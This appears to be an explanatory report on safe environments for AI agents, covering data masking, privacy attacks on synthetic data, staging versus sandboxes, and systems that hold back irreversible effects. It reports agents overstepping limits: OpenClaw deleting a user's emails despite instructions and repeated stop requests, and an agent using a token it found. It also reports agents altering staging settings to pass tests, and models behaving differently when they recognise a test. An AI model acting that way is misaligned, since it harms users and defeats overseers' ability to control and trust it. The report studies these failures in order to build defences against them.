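| Schema only | Tables, columns and types | Nobody |
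| Hand-written fixtures | Links, and any odd cases the author thinks of | Nobody, if the author invents them |
| Subsetting | Everything except volume and some rare records | Everyone in the subset |
| Masking | Links, volume, most values and history | Anyone whose remaining details are distinctive |
| Synthetic data from a trained model | Many distributions and correlations | Mostly people with unusual records |
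| The same with differential privacy | Common patterns | Nobody beyond a set limit |

### Empty tables, invented records and subsets

A schema-only copy has no rows. It suits an agent writing new code against an existing database, but many mistakes don't show on an empty table. For example, a new rule that every customer must have a different email address can be added to an empty table without an error, but fails in production if two customers share an address.

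Fixtures are small sets of invented records that developers write by hand. They can include unusual cases, such as two customers who share an address or a patient aged 107. Fixtures are safe, take little work to create, and are enough for many coding tasks, but they only contain problems that someone has already thought of.

Subsetting copies a small part of the real data. The owner of a clinic's database might choose 2,000 of its 200,000 patients, then copy their records, all their visits, and the records of the doctors named in those visits. The copying has to stop there, because including the doctors' other visits would bring in more patients, then more doctors, and soon the whole database.

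Copying the records of 2,000 randomly chosen people out of 200,000 exposes 99% fewer people than copying the full set, but those 2,000 are just as exposed as they would be in a full copy. A random subset can also miss rare records. If one record in 10,000 is malformed, a subset of 2,000 records has an 82% chance of containing none. The owner should deliberately include some malformed records and mask the personal data in the whole subset.

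### Masking a patient table

Masking replaces identifying or secret values with substitutes. To keep the links between tables, it must replace the same value with the same substitute everywhere. Here it has changed the numbers and names of three invented patients:

| Patient number | Masked number | Name | Masked name | Birth date | Sex | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4821936 | 1065582 | Ruth Adler | Carla Voss | 14 March 1951 | F | 40217 |
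| 7730254 | 5518307 | Tom Okafor | Peter Lang | 2 August 1988 | M | 40217 |
| 2094471 | 8342960 | Ines Duarte | Nora Weiss | 27 November 1979 | F | 40219 |

A second table lists visits by patient number. Ruth Adler has two, on 2 June 2026 for diabetes and on 30 June for a foot ulcer. Masking changes her number to 1065582 in both tables, so a query that joins them still finds two visits by one patient. If the masking program drew a new random number for every row, the query could not match the visits to a patient.

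The owner can keep the list of substitute patient numbers outside the sandbox, or compute the substitutes with a secret key. A plain hash of a seven-digit patient number is not safe, because anyone can hash all ten million possible numbers in seconds and look up the original. If the hash is also cut down to seven digits, about 2,000 pairs among 200,000 patients would share a number, and the application would treat each pair as one person.

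Free text needs separate treatment. If a nurse wrote "Ruth's son will drive her" in the notes, the masked record still contains her name.

A neighbour who knows Ruth Adler's date of birth can probably find her record even with her name removed, if it still lists her postcode, birth date and sex. Suppose 10,000 people live in her postcode. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,400 combinations, so if each were equally likely, about 84% of residents would have a unique combination. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, cite a similar estimate by Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, birth date and sex identify 87% of Americans, and a later estimate of 99.98% for 15 attributes.

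If the masking program keeps only the birth year and invents the day, about 62 residents match each combination. The program can instead shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. With a shift of up to 30 days either way, about ten women in the postcode would fit Ruth Adler's record. Shifting preserves the 28 days between her visits, which an agent that schedules follow-up appointments may need. But anyone who knows the true date of one visit can work out the shift and recover her birth date.

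### Synthetic data from trained models

Synthetic data consists of artificial records. Some generators follow rules that people write from public statistics, so they have no real records to reveal. Others train a model on real records and draw new ones from it, which preserves more of the patterns in the real data but can reproduce parts of those records.

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested the popular claim that synthetic data from trained generators is anonymous. An attacker saw a synthetic dataset and had to guess whether a given person's record was in the original data. The researchers scored each person's protection from 0, where the attacker did as well as with the real data, to 1, where the synthetic data gave no advantage. People chosen at random scored close to 1, but outliers scored lower. In a set of hospital records, four of the five outliers scored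 below 0.8 under one attack with all three generators, and one of those four scored close to 0 with one generator. The people at risk varied with the generator and the attack, so the data's owner could not have predicted who they would be.

Golob and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 14 attacks on 13 ways of releasing a table. Their attacker knows some facts about a person and uses the released table to guess the rest. A correct guess may only mean that the table shows what similar people are like, rather than that it copies the person's record. To tell these apart, they attacked both people in the source data and people from the same population who were not in it. The scores below are for guessing whether someone's income is high when the attacker knows everything else. Always giving the same answer scores 50.

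| Method | People in the source data | People not in it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (deletes records with rare combinations) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Rank swapping (exchanges values between records) | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| TabDDPM (a diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (a statistical generator) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST (differentially private, ε = 1) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

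TabDDPM reveals far more than Synthpop about the people in its training data, especially unusual ones, though the two reveal similar amounts about people outside it. *MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) also found that the output of diffusion models for tables is enough to reveal who was in the training data.

Golob and colleagues didn't test masking with consistent substitutes, but it is probably at least as exposed as cell suppression, because it leaves the same columns unchanged and deletes nobody's record. Dataset size also matters. On health data, growing the table from 1,000 to 100,000 rows raised the attack score for cell suppression from 58.6 to 87.1, since fewer combinations were rare enough to delete. The same growth lowered the score for TabDDPM, a diffusion model, from 75.1 to 47.7, so a diffusion model is riskiest for a company with little data.

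Some vendors' main evidence that synthetic data is safe is a measure of how much it resembles the real records, which is a weak test. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) describes an attack that reconstructed outliers from the training data despite such checks, and Golob and colleagues found no measure of resemblance that reliably predicted the risk. To find out how much a dataset leaks, its owner has to run privacy attacks on it.

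### Tables written by language models

A developer may paste real rows into a chatbot and ask for more like them. The chatbot's provider then has the real data, and the generated rows may contain parts of it.

In *When Tables Leak*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for digits that models had copied from real rows into synthetic ones. Their attack writes each record as a string of characters and counts the edits needed to turn it into the nearest synthetic row. An unusually low count suggests that the model saw that record. They gave three models between 32 and 128 real rows and measured how well the attack separated those rows from others, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The attack's average score was 0.63 against Llama 3.3 70B, 0.58 against TabPFN-v2, which is built for tables, and 0.54 against GPT-4o-mini.

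Some runs leaked far more than these averages. In the 20 worst of Llama's 315 runs, the attack identified an average of 64% of the source rows with no false alarms. Leakage was greater when the model had fewer examples, as is usual when someone pastes rows into a chat.

Ward and colleagues conclude that larger models leak more. Three models are weak evidence for that, especially since TabPFN-v2 is small and leaked more than GPT-4o-mini. All three are also old, and current models may behave differently.

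Generating more rows also increases the privacy risk. With RealTabFormer, a generator that trains a language model on the real table, the attack's score rose by up to 20 percentage points when the synthetic table grew from the size of the original to ten times that size. An owner who needs a large table for speed tests should therefore generate a modest number of rows and duplicate them under new record numbers, since the duplicates reveal nothing more.

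*Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026) is more optimistic, describing a model pretrained to infer the general pattern behind a few real rows instead of memorising them. The approach is sensible, but TabPFN-v2 is also pretrained on tables and takes real rows as examples, and Ward and colleagues' attack identified all 128 example rows from one baseball dataset. For most sandboxes, it is simpler to give the language model the schema and a description of the business, and no real rows.

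### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output. A generator M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Generators usually achieve this by adding random noise to what they learn from the data. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit and more noise. Suppose some output has a 1% chance of appearing when Ruth Adler's record is absent. With her record included, the chance can rise to at most 1.1% if ε is 0.1, and to 2.7% if ε is 1. If ε is 10, it can rise to almost 100%, so the guarantee gives her almost no protection.

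In practice, attacks gained less from a large ε than this suggests. Golob and colleagues gave an attacker six demographic facts about each person and had it guess all the others. Always guessing the most common value scores about 10 on this test. Against MST, a standard attack scored 16.0 at ε = 0.1, 24.1 at ε = 10 and 25.4 at ε = 1,000. Against cell suppression, it scored 52.3. Above an ε of about 10, the protection comes mainly from the generator's simplified model of the data, and the noise adds little. A better attack might defeat that protection, and only a small ε rules this out.

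The guarantee also depends on correct code. Stadler and colleagues tested existing code for two differentially private generators at ε = 0.1. Every person should have scored at least 0.89 for protection, but two of the five outlier patients in the hospital data scored below 0.1. The programs had read the permitted range of each column from the real data, so one very large bill could widen the range and expose the patient. When the researchers supplied the ranges separately, most of the outliers received the promised protection.

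Noise strong enough to hide a person will also hide a rare malformed record, so an owner who uses differential privacy should add odd cases by hand. The noise also makes the data less accurate. On housing data with ε of 1 or less, prediction models trained on the output of two generators did worse than guessing the average. That would ruin a research dataset, but it hardly matters to an agent repairing a booking form. A bigger limitation for sandboxes is that these experiments used single tables, so they provide no evidence about links between tables.

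### Preparing the data once

The owner should prepare the data outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach the originals, and then branch the result for each agent. This way, fifty agents need only one round of masking.

Masking a branch of production in place can leave the real data recoverable. Dolt keeps earlier versions of a database, and Neon can restore a branch to an earlier point, so an agent with the right permissions could restore the unmasked data. To prevent this, the owner can export the masked rows into a new database and branch that one.

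### Rules on test data

Most rules on test data either discourage real records outside production or demand that the test environment be as secure as production.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card payments. Version 4.0.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5*, bans live card numbers from pre-production environments unless the environment is part of the company's protected zone for card data and meets every requirement that applies there. An expired card can still count as live, because issuers often reuse the number with a new date, according to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.5*. Masking should use published test numbers such as Stripe's, because random digits might match somebody's card. Under the next requirement, in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.6*, companies must remove test data and test accounts before a system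 goes into production, so a promoted change must not include seed data.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* allows live data in development and testing if the organisation approves, documents and controls its use, and protects the environment at the same level as the data in it (myctrl.tools, *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data*). The Australian government's rule is almost the same (myctrl.tools, *ISM-1420*).

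The international standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022, against which companies can be certified, is less specific. Its control 8.31 concerns the separation of development, test and production environments, according to the contents list of its companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, published by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection — Information Security Controls* (2022). Control 8.33 calls for organisations to select, protect and manage test information appropriately, according to Evolveum's *ISO/IEC 27001 Control 8.33*. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 added that sensitive information in a test environment needs controls such as masking or removal, according to ISMS.online's *ISO 27002 Control 8.33*.

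France's data protection authority, CNIL, is stricter. Its *Sheet n°11* (2020) advises developers not to use production data in development or testing at all, because people did not provide it for that purpose. It also warns that test copies spread the data to more places and expose it to people who don't need it. It recommends building a dummy dataset that resembles the real one.

The PCI and NIST rules allow a company to give an agent a branch of production, but every branch then needs production's safeguards, which makes branching much less attractive. Masking the data avoids this only if it is thorough, because a record that can still be traced to a real person remains personal data under European law.

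### Two approaches in health care

Health care has strong reasons to keep real records out of test systems, and developers there have tried both rule-based synthesis and masking.

Synthea is an open-source program that simulates the lives of artificial patients. Each disease has a module, a flow chart with probabilities. In the ear infection module, a child's risk depends on age, an infection leads to a doctor's visit, and the visit may lead to an antibiotic or a painkiller. The modules draw on public statistics and clinical guidelines, so there are no real patients to identify. The US Department of Veterans Affairs was using Synthea by 2018 to fill a test environment for outside developers, according to API Evangelist's *Synthetic Healthcare Records For Your API Using Synthea* (2018).

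*The validity of synthetic clinical data* (Chen, Chun and colleagues, 2019) compared about 1.2 million Synthea patients with published figures for Massachusetts, whose population they were meant to resemble.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible adults screened for colorectal cancer | 63% or 68.7% (the paper gives both) | 77.3% |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission for a flare-up of chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7% |
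| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% |
| Blood pressure under control after a diagnosis of hypertension | 0% | 74.5% |

The figure for lung disease is based on only 409 admissions, and a broader definition raised it to 5.7%. The zeros are more serious. If an agent broke the part of a system that records surgical complications, no test on these patients would reveal it, because none of them had any. Synthea follows guidelines for how care should go, so it misses much of what happens when care goes wrong. Later versions may have closed some of these gaps.

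*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses masking instead. This test for medical agents contains 785,207 records from 100 real Stanford patients. Names, addresses and record numbers had already been removed from the source database, and each patient's dates had been shifted. Jiang and colleagues added invented names, phone numbers and addresses, and random seven-digit record numbers in the hospital's format.

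The data is realistic, but the environment falls short as a sandbox because agents can't write to it. When an agent orders a drug, the test program checks that the request is readable, reports success and never sends it to the server, so an agent that looks for its order afterwards won't find it. The researchers chose this design because the server takes about 90 seconds to start, and real writes would have meant resetting it for every task.

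Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, fixed this by giving each task its own container with its own server and patient record. The server carries out the agent's orders, and the grading program then checks the stored result. They also used masked Stanford records because, they argue, fully synthetic ones usually lack the irregularities and long histories of real patients.

They changed more of the data, adjusting demographic details and some clinical values, and had physicians check that the records still made medical sense. This extra step is worthwhile because several years of exact laboratory results are nearly unique to one patient. Someone who already has those results could otherwise find the patient's record even with every name replaced and every date shifted.

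### Planting fake records and secrets

Masking can fail without anyone noticing, for example when a developer adds a column that the masking program isn't set up to mask. To catch this, the owner can add an invented patient to the copy before masking, with a distinctive string in every field that needs masking, including the notes. After masking, a search for those strings will find any field that the program missed.

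A planted fake secret, often called a canary or honeytoken, can reveal a leak. The owner creates a key that grants no access but triggers an alarm when someone tries it, and leaves it in the sandbox where a real key might be. If every sandbox has a different key, the alarm also identifies the sandbox that leaked. An invented patient's email address can also serve as a honeytoken if the owner controls the domain. Any message to it means either that someone has obtained the address or that the sandbox can send real email.

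Sometimes the agent itself will set off the alarm. The agent at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file and used it, and an owner would much rather discover that behavior with a fake key. If the sandbox's network rules block the attempt, the alarm won't go off, so the owner should also search the log of blocked requests for the key.

If the alarm hasn't gone off, that is only weak evidence that nothing has leaked. Someone could copy the whole patient table and never try the key, or a model provider could keep the table in its stored prompts without anyone there looking at it.

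## Sandboxes compared with staging environments

A company that tests its software before release usually already has a staging environment, and may ask why its agents can't work there. Staging is a shared, long-lived environment for rehearsing the release of a new software version. Teams typically build the new version once, install that build in staging, and promote it to production only after it passes, as Real Python's *staging environment* explains.

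In *Working in pre-production environments*, the British government tells teams building digital services to make staging as close to the live service as possible and to do most of their testing there, including performance and penetration tests. Everyone on the team should also have access to a shared environment that shows the current state of the whole service. Teams should run quick experiments in development environments.

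A sandbox is closer to a development environment than to staging, because its owner expects the agent to break things. A team needs staging to keep working so that a failed test points to a fault in the release.

| | Staging environment | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Developers, testers and release software, often at the same time | Usually one agent |
| Lifetime | Usually months or years | One task, from minutes to days |
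| Match with production | The whole system, as closely as the budget allows | The parts the task needs, often with mocks for outside services |
| Cost | A second system that runs all the time | Storage for changed data, plus computing time during the task |
| If an agent wrecks it | Everyone's testing stops until someone repairs it | The owner deletes it and makes another |
| Credentials | The team's shared staging accounts | The agent's own, valid only in that sandbox |

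Suppose a company's staging servers cost $3,000 a month, and a sandboxed task needs a 20-cent-an-hour server for three hours. Each task costs 60 cents, so the company could run 5,000 of them a month for the price of staging. Staging may still be worth the money, since it tests things a sandbox leaves out, but a second staging environment would be an expensive way to give agents a place to write data.

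The cost of recovering from an error can matter more. The earlier example put *r*, the loss from a caught error, at $1 for a sandbox. If an agent empties the staging database, and ten people whose time costs $100 an hour wait two hours for someone to rebuild it, *r* is $2,000. With the earlier values of *p* and *d*, working in staging costs about 18 cents more per action than working in a sandbox, or $90 over a 500-action task.

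Staging also tends to hold stronger credentials, because the software that installs releases needs permission to change the environment. The PocketOS agent found its token while working in staging.

### How staging drifts away from production

A long-lived copy gradually stops matching the original, which engineers call drift. It usually starts with a reasonable change to one environment, such as when an engineer raises a memory limit in production to stop a crash and nobody does the same in staging. Split, a software vendor, recommends making such changes in a script that defines all the environments, so that they reach every one.

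Staging drifts from production as small omissions add up. If a company makes 50 changes a month to production and 2% of them never reach staging, the two differ in 12 ways after a year. archman.dev's *Parity with Production* gives an example of code that works in staging, on PostgreSQL 12 and Ubuntu Linux, but fails in production, on PostgreSQL 14 and Alpine Linux. An agent can add to the drift by changing a setting in staging to get a failing test to pass, and everyone who tests there afterwards inherits that setting.

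The site archman.dev recommends monthly audits that compare each environment with its written definition. These catch changes that people made by hand, but not differences written into the definition itself, such as a staging database a tenth the size of the live one. A more thorough remedy is to build a new staging environment for each release from a template of production and shut it down afterwards, as TechTarget's *Mimic production with the right staging environment* describes. Staging then lasts about as long as a sandbox, though the team still shares it.

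Sandboxes can go out of date too. A fresh branch of production matches the live data exactly, but most agents should get a masked copy, which ages. If the owner masked the data in January, a sandbox created in June holds five-month-old data, even if creating the branch took only a second. The owner should therefore repeat the masking regularly, and always after the production schema changes.

### Why agents spoil each other's tests

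Suppose a test product in staging has ten items in stock, and two agents read that number. One records a sale of three and writes seven, then the other records a sale of two and writes eight. The stock should be five, but it is recorded as eight, and the first agent's test now fails even though its code may be fine. Database researchers call this a lost update, and *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) lists it among the faults that arise when agents share state.

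*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a similar case in which several coding agents each worked on part of a larger task. One agent created a test file for its work on Markdown. Another agent, working on JSON, overwrote that file, and the first unknowingly continued with the wrong one.

Interference becomes much more likely as agents are added. If each of the other agents has an independent 2% chance of disturbing a given test, a test that runs alongside nine other agents has a 17% chance of being disturbed. With 49 others, the chance is 63%.

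Giving each agent its own files or tables to change helps less than it seems, because agents read far more than they write. Lyu and colleagues tested two agents on a cloud operations task, and one read a service's software version while the other was still repairing it. Each agent carried out its own task faithfully, but the system ended up in the wrong state.

A shared environment can also make a bad program pass. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tests for agents, has a task in which one program must work in both Python and C. The original tests run both sides in one environment, so the Python side can replace the compiled C program. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a fix that works much like a set of sandboxes. The test system runs the common setup once and saves a snapshot. Each test case then starts from its own copy, which the system destroys when the case ends.

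When agents work in separate sandboxes, someone still has to combine their results. Lyu and colleagues point out that a line-by-line merge detects only conflicts in the text, so the merged code may not compile. Two agents' changes can also pass every test in their own sandboxes but fail when combined. Staging is a good place to find such failures, provided the team knows which changes it has installed there.

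### The OpenClaw inbox

An agent can behave well for weeks in a clean test environment and still do damage on live data. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email, on a test inbox. It worked well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she let it work on her real inbox, asking it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to.

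The agent began deleting instead. A screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduces shows it planning to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing, then told it three times to stop, but it kept going. She had to run to the computer that hosted it. Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that a large part of the inbox was gone.

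Yue blamed the size of the real inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, the agent's software typically has a model summarise the session and then continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. Yue said that the real inbox triggered compaction, which the toy inbox had not done, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. Fortune (2026) reports that she called her reliance on the small test a "rookie mistake".

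This is Yue's own diagnosis, and it leaves some things unexplained. She told another user that she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but that she might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages, since she sent them after it started deleting.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in Context Compaction* that the fault Yue described can occur. They gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task and the same kind of instruction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails without approval after compaction in 30 of them.

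The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. But when the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so the missing instruction was only part of the problem. The sessions were not fully independent, because they came from 20 random seeds, with five different messages telling the agent to continue.

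Inbox size was therefore probably the difference that mattered. A test inbox as large as the real one would have had a good chance of exposing the fault, while more realistic emails in a small inbox would not have triggered compaction.

Ordinary performance tests can miss the same fault. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied how early compaction started during long coding and research tasks. For the two models with the largest contexts that compacted often enough to compare, scores hardly changed. On the software-building tasks, however, the first summary dropped an average of about one of the three rules against cheating, and about two were missing after the tenth. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions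 about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

An owner could make a small sandbox trigger compaction by lowering the threshold, but the test session needs to be as long as the real ones because a short session would make the test too easy. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, summaries kept about 90% of such instructions when sessions were 10,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and fewer as sessions grew.

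Read-only access would have been a simpler safeguard. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could make without permission to delete emails. Even if it had lost the instruction, it couldn't have deleted any.

### When sandbox success carries over to live data

Clean test runs are evidence about conditions like those tested. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 100 clean runs suggest a rate below 3%. Wang and colleagues saw no failures in 100 sessions before compaction, which would have suggested the same limit, but the agent failed in 30% of sessions after compaction.

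Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define a more useful measure, which they call false clearance risk:

false clearance risk = Pr(the agent fails in the real system | it passed in the simulation)

In a smart-home test, a simulator marked all 240 trials in which an agent switched lights as successful, but a camera caught brief failures in 42 of them (17.5%). In some trials, the light was still on a tenth of a second after the command to turn it off. Checks made once the light had settled found nothing wrong, so the failure matters only if the agent acts on the new state immediately.

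A second simulator didn't help, because it gave the same result as the first on every case both covered. A company that tests its agent against two mocks of the same outside service may have the same problem if the mocks share assumptions. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for agents that write to business databases, but sandboxes commonly leave out several features of live systems, and those omissions could cause false clearances.

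A sandbox doesn't reproduce the load on a live system. A change that locks the orders table for 20 seconds delays nobody in a sandbox, but in a live shop taking 30 orders a second, 600 orders have to wait.

In a sandbox, the data also changes only when the agent changes it, because nothing else is writing to it. On a live system, a customer may place an order after the agent lists inactive accounts but before it deletes them. An agent that never rechecks its list can pass its sandbox tests and still delete that customer's account. The owner can test for this with a simple script that changes records while the agent works.

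Many services have rate limits, which cap how many requests they accept in a given time. If an agent must update 20,000 records through a service that accepts 100 requests a minute, the job takes 200 minutes. If the agent's access token expires after an hour and nothing renews it, the agent stops after 6,000 records. In a test against a mock without the rate limit, the agent might finish in a few minutes, before the token expires, and the test would miss this failure.

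Real outside services also fail sometimes, and users phrase the same request in different ways. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) argues that single-run scores overestimate production reliability for such reasons. It cites an earlier finding that agents with a 60% success rate on single attempts may succeed consistently on only 25% of tasks. Repeating each sandbox test and making the mocks fail occasionally would give a more accurate estimate of reliability.

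Simulated customers are another weak point. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises research in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests with real people, the simulations overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones.

More realistic tests also tend to find more unsafe behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports this pattern across tests of similar risks. The tests differed in other ways too, so realism may not be the only cause.

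Recent models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which links such recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic says that a model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model took real people for part of a simulation.

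### Choosing an environment

A sandbox is better than a staging environment when many attempts will fail. An agent that tries six ways of restructuring a table should have a separate branch for each, and fifty agents fixing separate bugs should not share a database. Destructive integration tests also belong in a sandbox, as do comparisons between models. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that candidates must face matching conditions, but a shared staging system may change between runs.

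Staging is better for testing the whole system, such as whether changes from four teams work together or whether the new version can handle a holiday sale. It may also be the only option when a partner, such as a bank, provides a single test connection that takes weeks to arrange. An agent can still run the tests and read the logs without permission to delete the staging database.

Split suggests testing in production with feature flags as another way to avoid drift. These flags are switches that turn new code on or off. This can work well for a redesigned checkout page that only a few customers see at first, but it doesn't make an agent's write access safe, because a flag that controls who sees the page doesn't limit what a deletion command removes.

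Some work needs both environments. Suppose an agent has to split customers' full names into two database columns. It can develop the conversion in a sandbox, where it may ruin the table several times on names that don't fit the pattern. The team then installs the change in staging with the new version of the application and checks that the billing and delivery software still finds the names.

Deploying a new agent is a kind of release, so the same applies to an email assistant like Yue's. Small disposable inboxes are good for trying hundreds of odd requests. Before the assistant gets write access to a real inbox, it should also run in a full-size test account at the real email provider, in sessions long enough to trigger compaction several times.

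## Emails, payments and other effects outside the sandbox

Suppose an AI agent at a travel agency is booking a customer's trip. It reserves a hotel room, asks an airline to hold a seat, charges the customer's card $900 and emails a confirmation. When it then tries to turn the held seat into a ticket, the airline refuses because the hold has expired. The agency restores the agent's sandbox from a snapshot taken before the task.

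After the agency restores the snapshot, the sandbox shows no trip, but the hotel still has a reservation and the customer still has the charge and the email. Restoring changes only the agency's data, and the hotel, the card company and the customer's email provider keep their own records. The restore can even make matters worse if it erases the only copy of the hotel's confirmation number, which the agency needs to cancel the room.

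### Imitation services

The agency can avoid the problem by connecting the sandbox to imitations of the outside services. A Stripe sandbox returns simulated objects, such as a customer or a payment. Stripe designed its test mode to imitate card errors, disputes and refunds as well as successful payments. For email, a small program can accept each message and save it to a folder instead of sending it. The agency may have to write its own mocks of the hotel and airline services.

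If the trip booking then fails at the last step, the agency discards the sandbox and has nothing to undo. This works only if the sandbox replaces every real service, since a real email account would still send the customer a confirmation.

Simulated services can't book a real trip. When an agent restructures a database in a sandbox, its owner can promote the result to production, but can't do the same with a simulated payment or hotel booking. The agent has to repeat the whole job with the real services, and it may not do it the same way. Simulated services are therefore useful for developing and testing an agent, but they don't protect the real booking.

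The mock service may also be more lenient than the real one. If holds never expire in a mock airline system, the agent can pass every test and still charge real customers for trips without getting them tickets.

### Holding effects back

When the agent works on the real booking, the agency can delay effects that it can't undo. The email tool saves the message in an outbox and returns a "queued" status to the agent. The tool sends the message if the task succeeds, or deletes it if the airline refuses the ticket.

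The agent can't delay every action, because it needs the airline's answer to know whether the trip is possible. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar trip to explain how to determine which actions to delay. Its system sits between the agent and its tools, and someone labels each tool by whether its effects are reversible. The system lets the agent reserve the hotel immediately, since the agency can cancel for a fee, but holds the email until the end. If a step fails, the system cancels the reservations and discards the email.

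Atomix also handles several agents working on the same booking. It gives each task a place in a fixed order and records what the task reads and changes. It releases the task's held effects only when no earlier task can still touch the same booking. If an earlier task changes something a later one relied on, the later one must start again. In 100 simulated runs with four agents making conflicting changes, Atomix allowed no conflicts, while locking the booking only during each call allowed about five per run.

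Mohammadi and colleagues tested the outbox with 500 tasks that should have ended without an email, for example because of a failed tool or a timeout.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool mislabelled | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

In a matching set of tasks that should each have sent an email, Atomix and every method compared with it delivered all 500. Atomix's score of zero unwanted emails is unsurprising, because it was still holding the messages in the outbox, and two older methods that also held the email scored zero too. The result for mislabelled tools is more informative, because Atomix depends on someone classifying each tool correctly, and Waghmare and Sufi's registry suggests that people often disagree about such labels.

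Holding effects back made little difference to recovery in general. When 30% of tool calls failed in a set of customer-service tasks, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 when restoring a checkpoint. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is mostly in handling irreversible effects.

The agency can also change the order of the steps. Cancelling a payment before it completes costs nothing, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. The agent could therefore reserve the money on the card, buy the ticket, and only then complete the payment and send the email. If the airline refused, the agency would then lose no more than the hotel's cancellation fee.

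Some messages can't be held until the trip is booked. If the agent emails the hotel to ask about wheelchair access, it needs the answer before booking. The agency also can't release two held effects as a single all-or-nothing step. If it sends the confirmation and the card payment then fails, the customer has a confirmation for an unpaid trip. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that Atomix can't prevent this, because the card company and the email provider would both have to support a joint commit, and ordinary services don't. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out. The agency should therefore complete the payment before it sends the confirmation.

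### Cordon: one decision for the whole task

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, hold back more than Atomix does. Their system treats all the steps of a task as one unit, which it either commits or rolls back:

1. While the agent works, Cordon writes its file changes to a separate copy and puts its outgoing messages and requests in an outbox.
2. It records which earlier results each step used.
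3. At the end, it checks the whole chain of steps against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. A person may have to approve some of the effects.
4. If the check passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

The record of earlier results lets Cordon catch problems that no single step reveals. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may give away the key. A filter that searches for the exact key would miss a reworded version, but Cordon can still trace the message to the log.

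Before committing, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to apply, so that it can finish or reverse the file changes when it restarts after a crash. If it may already have sent a message, it doesn't send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed. Some messages may therefore never go out, but that is usually better than charging a customer twice.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Cordon stopped every one, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late.

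This is a good result, but the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for and compared it with their own imitations of other defences. On samples from two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90% against 87.5% on one, and 100% for both on the other), so the checks don't seem to interfere with ordinary work.

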